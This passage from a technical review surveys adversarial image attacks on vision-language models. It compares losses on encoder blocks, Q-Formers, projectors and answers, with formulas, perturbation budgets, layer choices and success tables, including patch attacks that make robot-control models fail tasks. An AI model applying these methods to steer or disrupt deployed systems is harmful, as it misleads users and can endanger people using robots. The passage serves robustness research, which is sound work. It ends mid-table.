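Using intermediate blocks helped some models more than others, and the differences in starting failure rate don't fully explain why. With pictures at the final output, the attack failed on 16.8% of images for UniDiffuser and 16.7% for BLIP-2. Using the pictures at intermediate blocks instead removed a tenth of the failures on UniDiffuser and more than half of those on BLIP-2. It removed almost four fifths on LLaVA, which had the most room for improvement. Encoder depth doesn't explain the order of these gains either, since LLaVA's encoder has more blocks than UniDiffuser's but fewer than BLIP-2's.

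A more plausible explanation is that L_feat includes the patch tokens, whereas L_anc acts only on the pooled output. UniDiffuser uses the pooled output, which L_anc already targets. BLIP-2 uses the patch tokens as well, and LLaVA uses only the patch tokens. The gains rise from UniDiffuser to BLIP-2 to LLaVA. If Wang and colleagues number the blocks from 0, as much software does, their block 22 in ViT-L is the second-to-last block, whose output LLaVA uses.

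This remains a hypothesis, because Wang and colleagues did not run L_feat with the class token or the patch tokens alone. VT-Attack's results are consistent with it, since its patch-token losses beat its class-token loss on LLaVA and lost most of that advantage on models with a Q-Former. If the hypothesis is right, much of the improvement on LLaVA comes from using patch tokens rather than from including earlier blocks. A loss on the average patch token at only the block from which LLaVA takes its image features should then do almost as well as the three depths together.

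### Universal perturbations and the middle blocks

In *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied depth in a different kind of attack, the universal perturbation, in which the attacker adds the same change to every image. They trained theirs on 200,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255, aiming only to make the answers wrong.

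Kim and colleagues also targeted the queries, keys, values (the content that attention mixes) and attention weights inside the encoder blocks. For each of these, they trained perturbations that push the vectors away from their clean versions in the early, middle or late blocks, or in all of them. They then measured how far the language model's final hidden state had moved just before the answer. On LLaVA-1.5, perturbing the values in the middle blocks lowered the hidden state's cosine similarity to its clean version to 0.41, compared with 0.85 for the early blocks and 0.92 for the late blocks.

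The share of changed answers on a classification task shows a similar pattern:

| Value vectors attacked in | LLaVA-1.5 (CLIP) | InstructBLIP (EVA-CLIP) | Qwen2.5-VL (own encoder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early blocks | 65.5% | 62.7% | 90.3% |
| Middle blocks | 93.6% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| Late blocks | 36.2% | 66.4% | 91.6% |
| All blocks | 21.8% | 40.5% | 88.9% |

Kim and colleagues attribute this to the middle blocks' role in combining local details into a description of the scene. Early blocks still hold local signals, while late blocks work on already combined information. Changing the values in the middle blocks alters the content as the encoder spreads it across the image.

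They conclude that the middle is the most vulnerable region for all four components, but their table has exceptions. For LLaVA-1.5, attacks on queries changed 60.7% of answers in the early blocks and 35.8% in the middle, while attacks on keys changed 81.4% and 48.0%. For Qwen2.5-VL, attacks on values changed at least 88.9% of answers at every depth, so depth made little difference. Part of that success is noise, because in the main tests two of this model's answers to the same clean image counted as different in 20.4% of cases. The strong effect of depth therefore comes from CLIP and EVA-CLIP.

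It is also odd that, for all three models, attacking every block together did worse than attacking any one group. Kim and colleagues say that attacking everything dilutes the effect, but dilution should give a result between those of the best and worst groups. This suggests that the optimisation got stuck, which may be a particular risk when one perturbation has to work for thousands of different photographs.

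Other evidence suggests that late features are not inherently robust. VEAttack, which computes a separate perturbation for each image, ruined most of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a loss on the encoder's output patch tokens and a budget of only 2/255. In Kim and colleagues' classification test, a universal perturbation trained on the final image embedding changed only 26.9% of LLaVA-1.5's answers, despite a budget of 16/255. Late blocks may respond too differently to different images for one fixed perturbation to work on all of them. If so, part of the middle blocks' advantage is specific to universal attacks.

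Kim and colleagues chose blocks 14–17 for CLIP ViT-L, 14–28 for EVA-CLIP and 12–21 for Qwen2.5-VL's encoder after a finer search. A perturbation computed on EVA-CLIP worked on both InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, and one computed on CLIP worked on two versions of LLaVA. All of these transfers were between models with different language models but the same encoder.

### How long a token stands for its patch

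The depth of a loss also determines what a patch token still represents. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, came upon this question while using adversarial changes for privacy. They want a model to overlook one region of a photograph, such as a person, and still describe the rest. For the set R of patches in that region, the method minimises

Σ_l [ Σ_i Σ_j∈R A_l(i, j) + Σ_j∈R ‖v_l,j‖ ]

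over the encoder's first L blocks. A_l(i, j) is the attention that token i pays to patch j in block l, v_l,j is that patch's value vector, and both terms also run over the attention heads. Low attention and small values keep the region's content from spreading to other tokens. The attack uses the victim's own encoder and, in the main tests, no fixed pixel budget.

On LLaVA, attacking the first block was enough, and the model still detected the hidden object in only 1.7% of images. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP required more blocks:

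| Blocks attacked | BLIP-2: object detected | InstructBLIP: object detected |
|---|---|---|
| First 8 | 11.0% | 17.9% |
| First 16 | 6.5% | 11.5% |
| First 24 | 6.1% | 10.5% |
| First 32 | 65.4% | 79.1% |

To explain the collapse after block 24, Brachemi Meftah and colleagues averaged the attention patterns of BLIP-2's encoder over 1,000 clean images. Tokens mainly attended to themselves and their neighbours up to about that depth, but this pattern disappeared in later blocks. They infer that a token in the later blocks no longer represents a single patch, so suppressing the tokens at the region's positions no longer hides the region.

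The attention maps support a change in how the encoder works around block 24, but the collapse may have a simpler cause. With 32 blocks, the attacked images were almost identical to the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.984 (1 means no difference). With 24 blocks, the figure for BLIP-2 was 0.893. The 32-block attack also finished in 38 seconds instead of 67, although each step passed through more blocks. The attack stops when it no longer makes progress, so it probably stopped early. Because the images barely changed, the result can't show where the encoder holds information about a region.

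Comparing an adversarial image with its target patch by patch makes sense only while each token mainly describes its own patch. SGHA-Attack averages over all patch tokens, so that comparison does not depend on position. If tokens do lose their link to individual patches, this is an advantage in the two of its three ViT-g blocks that lie beyond block 24.

### Classifier losses on CLIP-type encoders

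The intermediate-layer attacks from image classification have had few direct tests on these encoders. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, provide the most useful one. They adapted dispersion reduction, which flattens a feature map, and Neural Representation Distortion (NRD), which maximises the Euclidean distance between clean and adversarial features. They compared both with their own method, Patch Representation Misalignment (PRM). If z_l,j(x) is token j after block l, PRM solves

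minimise Σ_l Σ_j cos( z_l,j(x + δ), z_l,j(x) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

This loss is close to VEAttack's, but extended to every block and to the class token. The surrogates were a CLIP ViT-B/16 and a convolutional encoder, CLIP ConvNeXt-L. None of the captioning models used either encoder, so these tests measure transfer between encoders. With the ViT-B/16 as surrogate, LLaVA's caption score fell from 106.9 on clean images to 57.0 with PRM, but only to 101.1 with NRD and 105.0 with dispersion reduction. OpenFlamingo's score fell from 87.3 to 45.3 with PRM, 71.1 with NRD and 75.6 with dispersion reduction.

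The classifier losses appear to hardly work on CLIP, and for NRD the choice of distance seems to be an important reason. Hu and colleagues also tried a version of PRM that treats each block's features as one long vector, as NRD does, but keeps the cosine. On one segmentation model, this version lowered the score from 46.2 to 12.1, while NRD lowered it to 27.3 and the ordinary patch-by-patch PRM to 4.2. Mei and colleagues likewise found the cosine much stronger than Euclidean distance for captions. PRM's lead over NRD also depended on how the surrogate was trained. On the same segmentation model, the lead shrank from 23 points to 11 when the surrogate was a ViT-B trained on labels instead of captions.

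The result for dispersion reduction is harder to trust. The original method attacked one middle layer, but Hu and colleagues applied it to all blocks at once. Their printed formula also has a minus sign in front of the standard deviation, so minimising the formula, as they do with PRM, would increase the variation in the features. If their code follows the formula, they tested the opposite of the original method. Kim and colleagues got much better results by training a universal perturbation with a loss on the standard deviation of the middle-layer value vectors. In the classification task, it changed 70.1% of LLaVA-1.5's answers and 77.9% of InstructBLIP's, while a cosine loss changed 93.6% and 93.7%. Their test covered EVA-CLIP as well as CLIP, but the victim models again contained the surrogate encoders.

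Hu and colleagues also compared depths directly, using segmentation models as victims. These models assign a category to every pixel, and the score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, so a lower score means a stronger attack. The surrogate is the ViT-B/16, and all four victims below have different encoders.

| Part attacked | CAT-Seg (ViT-L) | SED (ConvNeXt-B) | FC-CLIP (ResNet-50) | FC-CLIP (ConvNeXt-L) |
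|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50.4 | 46.2 | 54.9 | 63.2 |
| All tokens, all blocks | 22.4 | 11.6 | 13.3 | 34.4 |
| All tokens, block 6 | 30.8 | 15.4 | 18.4 | 41.6 |
| All tokens, last block | 35.0 | 23.8 | 26.3 | 48.3 |
| Class token, all blocks | 41.4 | 30.0 | 34.3 | 54.1 |

Attacking all blocks worked best on every victim model, the reverse of what Kim and colleagues found for universal perturbations. Hu and colleagues suggest that different victims draw on different blocks, so an attacker who can't know which ones matter should disturb them all. They liken this to attacking an ensemble of surrogates within one network. Their results are some of the best evidence for attacking intermediate blocks, because the attack transferred between quite different architectures.

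The evidence that attacking the middle block works better than attacking the last one is weaker. Six of the seven scores that Hu and colleagues report for the last block are identical to scores they report elsewhere for attacking all blocks without random resizing, so one of the two rows is probably a copying mistake. With the ConvNeXt surrogate, attacking the last layer worked better, but the layer treated as the middle one was in the network's first stage.

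Attacks on segmentation models also work better with losses that cover every patch, because these models need a description of each small area. Answering a question about the main object doesn't require that detail, so the weak result for the class token here doesn't show that it is a poor target in general.

Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, study which layer to attack when the victim is a fine-tuned copy of the surrogate. Fine-tuning changes the early layers least, so Ban and Dong train a universal perturbation to make the first layer's activations as large as possible. In their tests on two ResNets and a vision transformer, attacking the lowest layers worked best on fine-tuned copies, although attacking middle layers worked best on the original training data. On the transformer, the first-layer attack produced an average error rate of 94.0% over ten classification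 datasets, compared with 27.0% for dispersion reduction.

On a CLIP ResNet-50, attacking the first layer alone no longer worked best. It gave an error rate of 81.0%, compared with 77.9% for dispersion reduction and 89.1% for an older method that raises the activations in every layer. Adding the second layer brought the rate to 91.4%. All the victims were classifiers, so it is uncertain whether the early layers would offer the same advantage against a vision-language model whose developers trained the encoder further, as the Qwen team did with SigLIP 2.

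None of these studies used SigLIP as a surrogate, and none tested ILA, FIA or NAA on CLIP or EVA-CLIP. Results from CLIP may not carry over to SigLIP, which has no equivalent of SGHA-Attack's class-token term, the one weighted more heavily than the patch-token term. There may also be less reason to avoid SigLIP's last block, since its patch tokens feed the pooled output. However, Qwen3-VL passes intermediate features separately to its language model.

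Wang and colleagues included two input-transformation methods from image classification in their comparison, OPS and BSR (which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image). They replaced the classification loss in both with a match to the target's embedding at the final output, so these results do not test intermediate losses. OPS had the highest average in the 2026 classifier benchmark, but here it achieved targeted success on only 15–52% of images, depending on the victim. BSR achieved 15–25%, and both did worse than plain MF-ii on all six open models.

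M-Attack, which also varies the input, scored only 11.1% on LLaVA in the same comparison. It did far better on LLaVA-13B in the test by Huang and colleagues, where the budget was twice as large and the surrogates did not include the victim's encoder. Random changes to the input keep an attack from overfitting to one encoder, which helps little if the victim contains that encoder. They also slow the attack, and 100 steps may not have been enough to compensate.

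### Do disruption and steering favour different depths?

Kim and colleagues recommend the middle of the encoder and Wang and colleagues its second half, but they disagree less than this suggests, because their ranges overlap in both CLIP ViT-L and EVA-CLIP. In CLIP ViT-L, Kim and colleagues chose blocks 14–17, and Wang and colleagues chose blocks 14, 18 and 22. In EVA-CLIP, Kim and colleagues chose blocks 14–28, and Wang and colleagues chose blocks 23, 30 and 37. Both groups found that the deepest blocks alone did worse.

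SGHA-Attack's results also show that blocks in the second half are enough for disruption. With pictures at blocks 14, 18 and 22, the target loss made LLaVA answer wrongly on 99.9% of images, even though no term in it directly pushes answers away from the true content. When the attacker computes a separate change for each image and has the victim's encoder, there is no sign that disruption requires earlier blocks.

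Steering could still depend more on the later blocks. A disruptive change only has to survive the rest of the encoder, and it may even grow there. Steering the answer also requires the later blocks to turn the altered features into a description of the target. Five generated pictures of a man flying a kite will differ in colour, texture and layout, so the average of their features in an early block may not resemble the features of any real picture. In later blocks, where the features describe what is shown, those of the five pictures should be more similar. This is conjecture, but it would be easy to check by measuring how similar the target pictures' features are after each block.

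The two attacks also do different kinds of damage. Under Kim and colleagues' universal perturbation, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 80.0% to 0.3%. Even a model that ignored the picture would get some of the yes-or-no questions right, but LLaVA-1.5 often produced repetitive or meaningless phrases. A perturbation that pushes value vectors this far from their normal range can stop the model from answering coherently, whereas a targeted attack needs the model to give a coherent answer about something else.

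The existing studies don't show whether the best depth depends on the attack's goal, because they differ in too many other ways. Kim and colleagues attack value vectors with one perturbation for all images, while Wang and colleagues attack block outputs with a new perturbation for each image. Their perturbation budgets also differ by a factor of two. A fair test would use one surrogate, one budget and the same tokens, and place the loss after each block in turn. At each depth, it would run one attack that pushes the features away from those of the clean image and another that pushes them towards a target. It would also need victims with other encoders. Only Hu and colleagues included such victims when comparing depths, and they did not try to steer the answer.

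## The case for the projector and the Q-Former

The projector converts an encoder's features into a form the language model can use, and developers train it to do this on large sets of image-text pairs. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) points out that even a change that has transferred to the victim's encoder must still pass through the projector and the language model before it alters the answer. A loss on the encoder's output does not account for this, whereas a loss placed after a projector measures only the changes that pass through one.

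The argument is strongest for a Q-Former, which condenses the image so much that an attack on the encoder may waste part of its perturbation budget on features that never reach the language model. However, the attacker computes the loss with the surrogate's projector, and the victim has its own, so the argument holds only if different projectors select similar information.

### InstructTA: guessing the instruction

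InstructBLIP's Q-Former takes both the image and the user's instruction as input, so the features it extracts depend on what the user asks. *INSTRUCTTA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a targeted attack. The attacker doesn't know the real instruction, so they use GPT-4 to guess an instruction that the target text would answer. GPT-4 also writes nine paraphrases of this guess, and Stable Diffusion generates a picture from the target text.

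Let M(x, p) be the Q-Former's output for image x and instruction p, x_t the generated picture and t the target text. As before, f and g are an image encoder and its matching text encoder. At each step, the attacker draws two of the ten instructions, p_i and p_j, at random and minimises

‖M(x + δ, p_i) − M(x_t, p_j)‖² − f(x + δ) · g(t), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The first term makes the photograph's Q-Former output resemble the target picture's, and the second applies the MF-it loss to the pooled output. Since the two images are usually paired with differently worded instructions, the match can't depend on one exact wording.

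The tests used 1,000 photographs, a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. GPT-4 judged whether the victim's answer and the target text described the same things.

| Victim | MF-it | MF-ii | InstructTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 40.1% | 41.4% | 51.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 23.3% | 22.3% | 30.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 16.4% |
| CogVLM | 7.1% | 6.3% | 10.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.8% | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| Otter | 1.7% | 1.8% | 3.7% |

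On the first three models, InstructTA's success rate was 25–29% higher than the better baseline's. The surrogate's Q-Former came from InstructBLIP, yet the relative gain on InstructBLIP was hardly larger than on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. The attack therefore doesn't seem to need the victim's exact Q-Former, although the Q-Formers of BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 are closely related to InstructBLIP's.

CogVLM, LLaVA-1.5 and Otter contain other encoders, so the Q-Former term had to transfer from EVA-CLIP, while the MF-it term still used the victim's own encoder. The Q-Former term evidently helped, since success on LLaVA-1.5 and Otter roughly doubled, but success remained below 5%.

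The ablations on BLIP-2 are more informative about the Q-Former. With one instruction and no MF-it term, the attack matches only after the Q-Former, and its success rate was 32.4%. MF-ii, which matches images at the pooled output, reached 41.4%, so moving the match to the Q-Former made the attack worse. Adding the paraphrases to the single-instruction version raised its success rate to 47.2%, adding MF-it instead raised it to 50.4%, and adding both raised it to 51.9%.

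Either addition alone thus fixed most of the weakness, and adding the other helped little. Matching under one instruction may overfit to one particular set of Q-Former features, and different wordings and a loss elsewhere in the model may both counteract this. In the ablations, adding the Q-Former to MF-it raised success from 40.1% to 50.4% even with a single instruction, so the Q-Former is also useful as a supplement.

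Wang and colleagues also swapped the instructions in the test, and the attack's success rate on BLIP-2 rose slightly, to 56.1%. All 11 instructions ask for some kind of description of the picture, so this is an easy test of whether the attack works with unknown prompts.

### IPGA: a Q-Former without a language model

BLIP-2 trains its Q-Former in two stages, first on image-text pairs without a language model, then connected to a frozen language model so that it learns to provide useful inputs. For their Intermediate Projector Guided Attack (IPGA), Cao and colleagues use the Q-Former as it is after the first stage. They expect attacks on this version to transfer better because it isn't fitted to any one language model, but their ablations don't compare it with a Q-Former from the second stage.

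The first-stage version is also more practical because its text transformer can embed a sentence or predict its words. This lets the attacker compare the image with text without running a large language model.

IPGA uses the three tasks on which the Q-Former originally trained. Write q_i for its 32 outputs for the adversarial image, t\* for the target text and t₀ for a caption of the clean image. The contrastive loss starts from the output that best matches a text:

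s(t) = max_i cos( q_i, e(t) )

L_con = −s(t\*) + max( s(t₀) − s(t\*), 0 )

Here e(t) is the text transformer's embedding of t. Because s(t) takes a maximum, the loss at each step acts directly on only the output that best matches the target, or on two outputs if a different one best matches the old caption. The second part of L_con pushes the image away from the old caption, but only while the old caption matches it better than the target does.

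The generation loss has the same form. If u(t) is the cross-entropy of text t, which is low when the text transformer assigns its words a high probability given the image, then

L_gen = u(t\*) + max( u(t\*) − u(t₀), 0 )

For the matching loss, a small classifier reads all 32 outputs after they have interacted with a text, and estimates the probability m(t) that the image and text belong together:

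L_match = −log m(t\*) − log( 1 − m(t₀) )

Finally, an encoder loss raises the pooled output's similarity z to the target text and, with half the weight, lowers its similarity to the old caption. For attacks on the whole image, IPGA minimises

0.25 · ( L_con + L_gen + L_match ) + 0.75 · ( −z(t\*) + 0.5 · z(t₀) )

The captioning tests used 1,000 photographs and a perturbation budget of 8/255, and every method used the victim's own encoder as its surrogate. The best earlier method was Chain of Attack on the first four models and MF-ii on LLaVA-NeXT.

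| Victim | Has a Q-Former | MF-it | Best earlier method | IPGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Yes | 60.8% | 74.5% | 87.4% |
| InstructBLIP | Yes | 59.9% | 68.7% | 75.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Yes | 59.9% | 74.8% | 87.2% |
| LLaVA | No | 37.6% | 49.5% | 51.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | No | 28.7% | 34.2% | 40.4% |

IPGA led by only 2.4 points on LLaVA, a difference that could be chance with 1,000 images. LLaVA's lack of a Q-Former can't fully explain the small lead, because LLaVA-NeXT also lacks one and IPGA led there by 6.2 points, about the same as on InstructBLIP, which has one.

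MF-it is a more useful comparison for judging what the Q-Former adds, because IPGA's encoder loss is MF-it's loss plus a term that pushes the image away from the old caption. IPGA beat MF-it by about 27 points on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, and by 12–15 points on the other three models. The gains were largest on models with a Q-Former, but the attack also improved on models without one.

Part of the gain on the LLaVA models may come from changes to the encoder's patch tokens and have little to do with projectors. The surrogate's Q-Former takes these tokens as input, so a loss on its outputs also changes the vectors that LLaVA uses. MF-it affects those vectors only indirectly. If this is the main reason for the gain, attacking the patch tokens directly should work better. SGHA-Attack does this and beat MF-ii by 35 points on LLaVA, while IPGA beat it by about five. The two studies differ in too many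 details for a strict comparison, but the difference in gains is large.

Cao and colleagues tried five weights for the Q-Former losses, from 0 to 1, and 0.25 gave the best CLIP score. Using only the encoder loss or only the Q-Former losses did worse, so both contribute. But the weight doesn't measure how much each contributes. Even at 0.25, the Q-Former losses may account for most of the gradient, because the encoder loss stays between −1.5 and 1.5, while the Q-Former part is the sum of three losses, two of which have no upper limit.

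### Changing one detail and keeping the rest

The Q-Former's separate outputs also let an attacker change one part of the image's content and preserve the rest. Each output can represent a different aspect of the image, so the attack can leave most of them unchanged. In one example, the attacker wants the model to call a brown house red but still recognise a boy's snowsuit.

At each step, Residual Query Alignment selects the three outputs most similar to the target text. It then penalises any change in the other 29:

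L_res = Σ_i∈R ‖q_i − q_i^clean‖²

R is the set of those 29 outputs. The attacker adds this penalty, with a small weight, to the three Q-Former losses and leaves out the encoder loss, because a pooled output describes the whole picture at once. (One passage in the paper gives the Q-Former losses a weight of 0 here, which would switch them off, but the text around it describes using only them.)

The test used 1,065 photographs, each with two questions that every victim model answered correctly on the clean version. The attack was meant to produce a specific false answer to one question, and the other question was about a different part of the picture. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of target questions for which the model gave the false answer, and the second is the share of unrelated questions it still answered correctly.

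| Victim | Chain of Attack | IPGA, Q-Former losses only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 81.7% / 60.9% | 83.0% / 80.6% | 83.3% / 85.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 76.8% / 70.1% | 83.2% / 80.5% | 85.8% / 86.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 64.7% / 65.8% | 66.6% / 70.8% | 66.9% / 74.2% |
| LLaVA | 61.2% / 64.6% | 66.3% / 74.7% | 65.5% / 76.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 51.6% / 74.0% | 53.9% / 82.3% | 52.4% / 83.4% |

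Most of the improvement over Chain of Attack on the unrelated questions came from the Q-Former losses. The penalty preserved another 3–6 points on models with a Q-Former and 1–2 points on the LLaVA models. It also lowered attack success on the LLaVA models by about one point, perhaps because the surrogate divides the picture into 32 outputs and the LLaVA models, which keep a token for every patch, have no matching division.

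These results are stronger evidence for attacking the Q-Former than the captioning tests are, because the attack used no encoder loss and still beat every baseline on the target question. On LLaVA, it scored 66.3%, compared with 47.0% for MF-it.

The perturbations are fragile, however. JPEG compression cut the success rate of the version with the penalty to 10–22%, depending on the model attacked. Purification with a diffusion model, which partly regenerates the image, cut it to about 10% or less.

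### How much comes from the stage itself?

IPGA differs from earlier attacks in both where it computes the loss and what kind of loss it uses. When Cao and colleagues tested the three Q-Former losses separately, the generation loss contributed most. This is an output loss, even though a small text transformer inside the Q-Former computes it. One could describe IPGA as an attack on a small captioning model made of an encoder and a Q-Former. Its success may therefore come from optimizing the image to produce particular words, rather than anything special about the projector's features.

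A fair test would compare two stages using the same distance measure. InstructTA's ablation comes closest to this, and in it the simplest form of Q-Former matching did worse than matching the pooled output.

*QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also isolates the effect of the stage attacked, but compares the Q-Former with the language model's answer. Its untargeted attack maximises the mean squared difference between the Q-Former's clean and adversarial outputs, while the alternative uses the usual loss on the answer. Both losses require questions, because InstructBLIP's Q-Former reads them, and the attacker may not know which questions users will ask. The table gives InstructBLIP's score on 32 photographs with 50 questions each, at a budget of 8/255. The score on clean images was 78.0, and lower scores mean a stronger attack.

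| Questions used to compute the image | Loss on the answer | Loss on the Q-Former |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 test questions | 42.4 | 44.4 |
| 25 random questions | 54.5 | 44.1 |
| One random question | 62.8 | 45.7 |

When the true questions were used, attacking either stage worked about equally well. With random questions about other pictures, the attack using the answer loss became much weaker, while the one using the Q-Former loss was hardly affected. The Q-Former attack also transferred better to captioning. Adversarial images computed with ten random questions lowered InstructBLIP's CIDEr score from 160.5 to 71.4 with the answer loss and to 16.9 with the Q-Former loss.

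The Q-Former attack also needed less time and memory because it never ran the language model. With ten random questions, it took 5% of the time and a fifth of the memory of an answer-based attack on all 50 true questions.

The Q-Former loss worked better on all four versions of InstructBLIP but on only two of the four versions of BLIP-2, whose Q-Former doesn't take the question as input. Including all the Q-Former's layers in the loss, instead of only the last, lowered InstructBLIP's score by another 1.5 points, about as much as scores varied between runs.

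These comparisons are all white-box, and none includes a loss on the encoder. Attacking the Q-Former doesn't require a question, which is an advantage over attacking the answer but not over attacking the patch tokens, because VEAttack attacks those without a question too.

Zhang and colleagues also measured transfer. Adversarial images computed on one version of InstructBLIP lowered MiniGPT-4's caption score from 89.7 to 12.9, but LLaVA's only from 116.9 to 82.3. MiniGPT-4 has the surrogate's encoder and a related Q-Former, while LLaVA has neither, so the result doesn't show whether the encoder or the Q-Former matters more.

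### Q-Former surrogates against video models

*Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares projectors by changing the surrogate model. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations for selected video frames on image models, copied them to neighbouring frames and tested the videos on four video-language models. Their untargeted attack, with a budget of 16/255, pushes both the encoder's features and the projector's outputs away from their clean versions. When the surrogate has a Q-Former, the attack also pushes the Q-Former's outputs away from captions of the video.

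The figures are the share of originally correct answers that became wrong.

| Surrogate | Projector, as the study classifies it | Chat-UniVi | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | VideoChat | Video-LLaMA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Linear | 41.3% | 43.3% | 50.3% | 56.7% | 47.9% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Linear | 45.0% | 42.1% | 49.8% | 57.2% | 48.5% |
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 48.4% | 45.5% | 63.1% | 74.9% | 58.0% |
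| InstructBLIP | Q-Former | 45.7% | 44.6% | 54.3% | 69.9% | 53.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Q-Former | 43.6% | 46.5% | 56.5% | 68.9% | 53.9% |

(The paper prints 46.7% as mPLUG-Owl's average, but its four results average 48.5%.)

Huang and colleagues conclude that the Q-Former's interaction between image and text makes attacks more transferable. But the Q-Former surrogates had a large advantage only on victim models that resembled them. On average, they beat the other surrogates by about three points on Chat-UniVi and LLaVA-NeXT-Video, compared with eight on VideoChat and 14 on Video-LLaMA. VideoChat and Video-LLaMA were both built from BLIP-2's encoder and Q-Former, whereas the other two use CLIP encoders.

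The three-point lead on the CLIP-based models is more interesting because the Q-Former surrogates won there despite having a different encoder. The lead still doesn't isolate the projector's effect, since only the Q-Former surrogates used the caption loss. mPLUG-Owl is also a doubtful example of a linear projector because, like the Q-Former, it gathers image features with learned queries.

The attack's encoder and projector losses each worked fairly well alone and better together. Varying the ratio of their weights from 1:5 to 5:1 hardly mattered, with average success staying between 46.4% and 48.6%.

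### The linear and multilayer projectors of most current models

Most current models use a small multilayer network as their projector, and few tests have placed the loss after one. In theory, the choice between a loss before the projector and one after it should matter less here than with a Q-Former. This kind of projector processes each patch token separately, and changes to the tokens probably survive it, as Mei and colleagues' measurements on LLaVA suggest. A loss after the projector should therefore respond to much the same changes as a loss before it, except that it gives more weight to the directions the projector amplifies. That helps if the victim's projector amplifies the same directions, but otherwise it could make the attack too specific to the surrogate.

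Methods designed for Q-Formers don't necessarily work on these models. *Improving Adversarial Transferability in MLLMs via Dynamic Vision-Language Alignment Attack* (Gu, Gu et al., 2025) keeps the loss on the answer but randomly shifts the Q-Former's attention to a different part of the image at each step, so the attack can't rely on one pattern of attention. An attack counted as successful only if the victim answered with exactly the word "unknown". With a version of InstructBLIP as the surrogate, the success rate on nine other Q-Former models, all with the same encoder, rose from 3–19% to 37–62%.

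LLaVA's projector has no attention to shift, so Gu and colleagues shifted the attention inside its language model instead. Images computed on LLaVA-1.5-7B succeeded in only 5.7% of cases against the 13B version, compared with 4.3% without the shifts, and in less than 3% against three other models. These results show that the benefit doesn't carry over to LLaVA, but the experiment didn't test a loss on the projector's output.

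In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenVLA and UniVLA, two models that control a robot from camera images and instructions. Both are fine-tuned versions of Prismatic-7B, an open vision-language model with a multilayer projector. The attack used Prismatic-7B as the surrogate and a visible patch covering 5% of the image as the perturbation.

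The loss pushes each token at the projector's output away from its clean version. It also makes the token less similar to that clean version than to the clean tokens at other positions. The figures are the share of simulated tasks the robot completed, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 93.1% |
| Random noise | 49.0% | 67.6% |
| Loss before the projector (adapted from an earlier attack, EDPA) | 46.2% | 59.1% |
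| Loss after the projector | 35.5% | 48.1% |

The loss after the projector did about 11 points better on both victims, but the two losses also differ in form. The EDPA version mainly scrambles which token belongs to which position, while the projector loss also directly lowers each token's similarity to its clean version. Pang and colleagues found that both parts of their loss contributed, so some of the lead probably comes from directly lowering similarity.

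They also traced the disturbance past the projector. In the language model's first layer, the patched image's tokens became more similar to the clean image's again, presumably because attention mixed in information from the unpatched area. The difference then grew in deeper layers. Damage at the projector's output is therefore an imperfect guide to damage later in the model.

The test doesn't cover current designs such as Qwen3-VL, whose projector merges four patch features into one token. This merging may discard more information than LLaVA's projector does, in which case it would matter more whether the loss is computed before or after the projector. None of these studies tried both losses.

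## The case for the language model's hidden states and answers

Researchers score an attack by the victim's answer, so the most direct loss is one on the surrogate's answer. A feature loss rests on a guess about which internal vectors matter and how they should change. An output loss needs no such guess. To make the surrogate answer a question q with the words y_1 to y_N, the attacker solves

minimise −Σ_i log p( y_i | y_1, …, y_(i−1), q, x + δ ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

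The surrogate can compute all N probabilities in one pass because the attacker supplies the earlier words of the answer. But each step takes a lot of computation because the gradient has to pass back through every layer of the language model, as well as the projector and the encoder.

### Goals that no picture shows

A targeted feature loss needs a picture or sentence that shows the target content, and some answers have neither. Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Answer It or Not?*, use adversarial images to protect privacy. The altered photograph should make a model answer "unknown" to private questions, such as how old a person is, without changing its answers to ordinary questions. Their attack alternates between two output losses, one for each kind of question. It also varies the embeddings of the private questions so that the image doesn't depend on their exact wording.

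With BLIP-2 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, the model answered "unknown" to 93.0% of private questions and kept 92.4% of its answers to ordinary ones. The attack used only a fifth of the private questions and a twentieth of the ordinary ones. In an ablation, leaving the question embeddings unchanged cut success on private questions from 80.6% to 65.0%. A loss on the encoder could be designed to erase private details from the image features, but it would not include the question.

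In *Hidden Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) set a goal even further from anything a picture could show. Their images make a model give a normal answer and then continue with tokens the user can't see, which wastes computing time. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 72% of answers ran to the limit of 2,048 tokens, and a judging model rated the visible part as highly as answers to clean images. This took 5,000 steps and a budget of 64/255. The rate was 29% at 16/255 and zero at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues applied these budgets after the model's image processor had normalised the pixel values, so they aren't directly comparable with pixel budgets in other studies. The test used only ten photographs.

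### What the direct route costs

Mei and colleagues compared VEAttack with two attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers: APGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, and an ensemble of several output-loss attacks. The table gives the model's scores after each attack and the attack's estimated time on the full dataset. On clean images, the model scored 115.5 on COCO captions and 37.1 on TextVQA.

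| Attack | COCO captions | Hours | TextVQA | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
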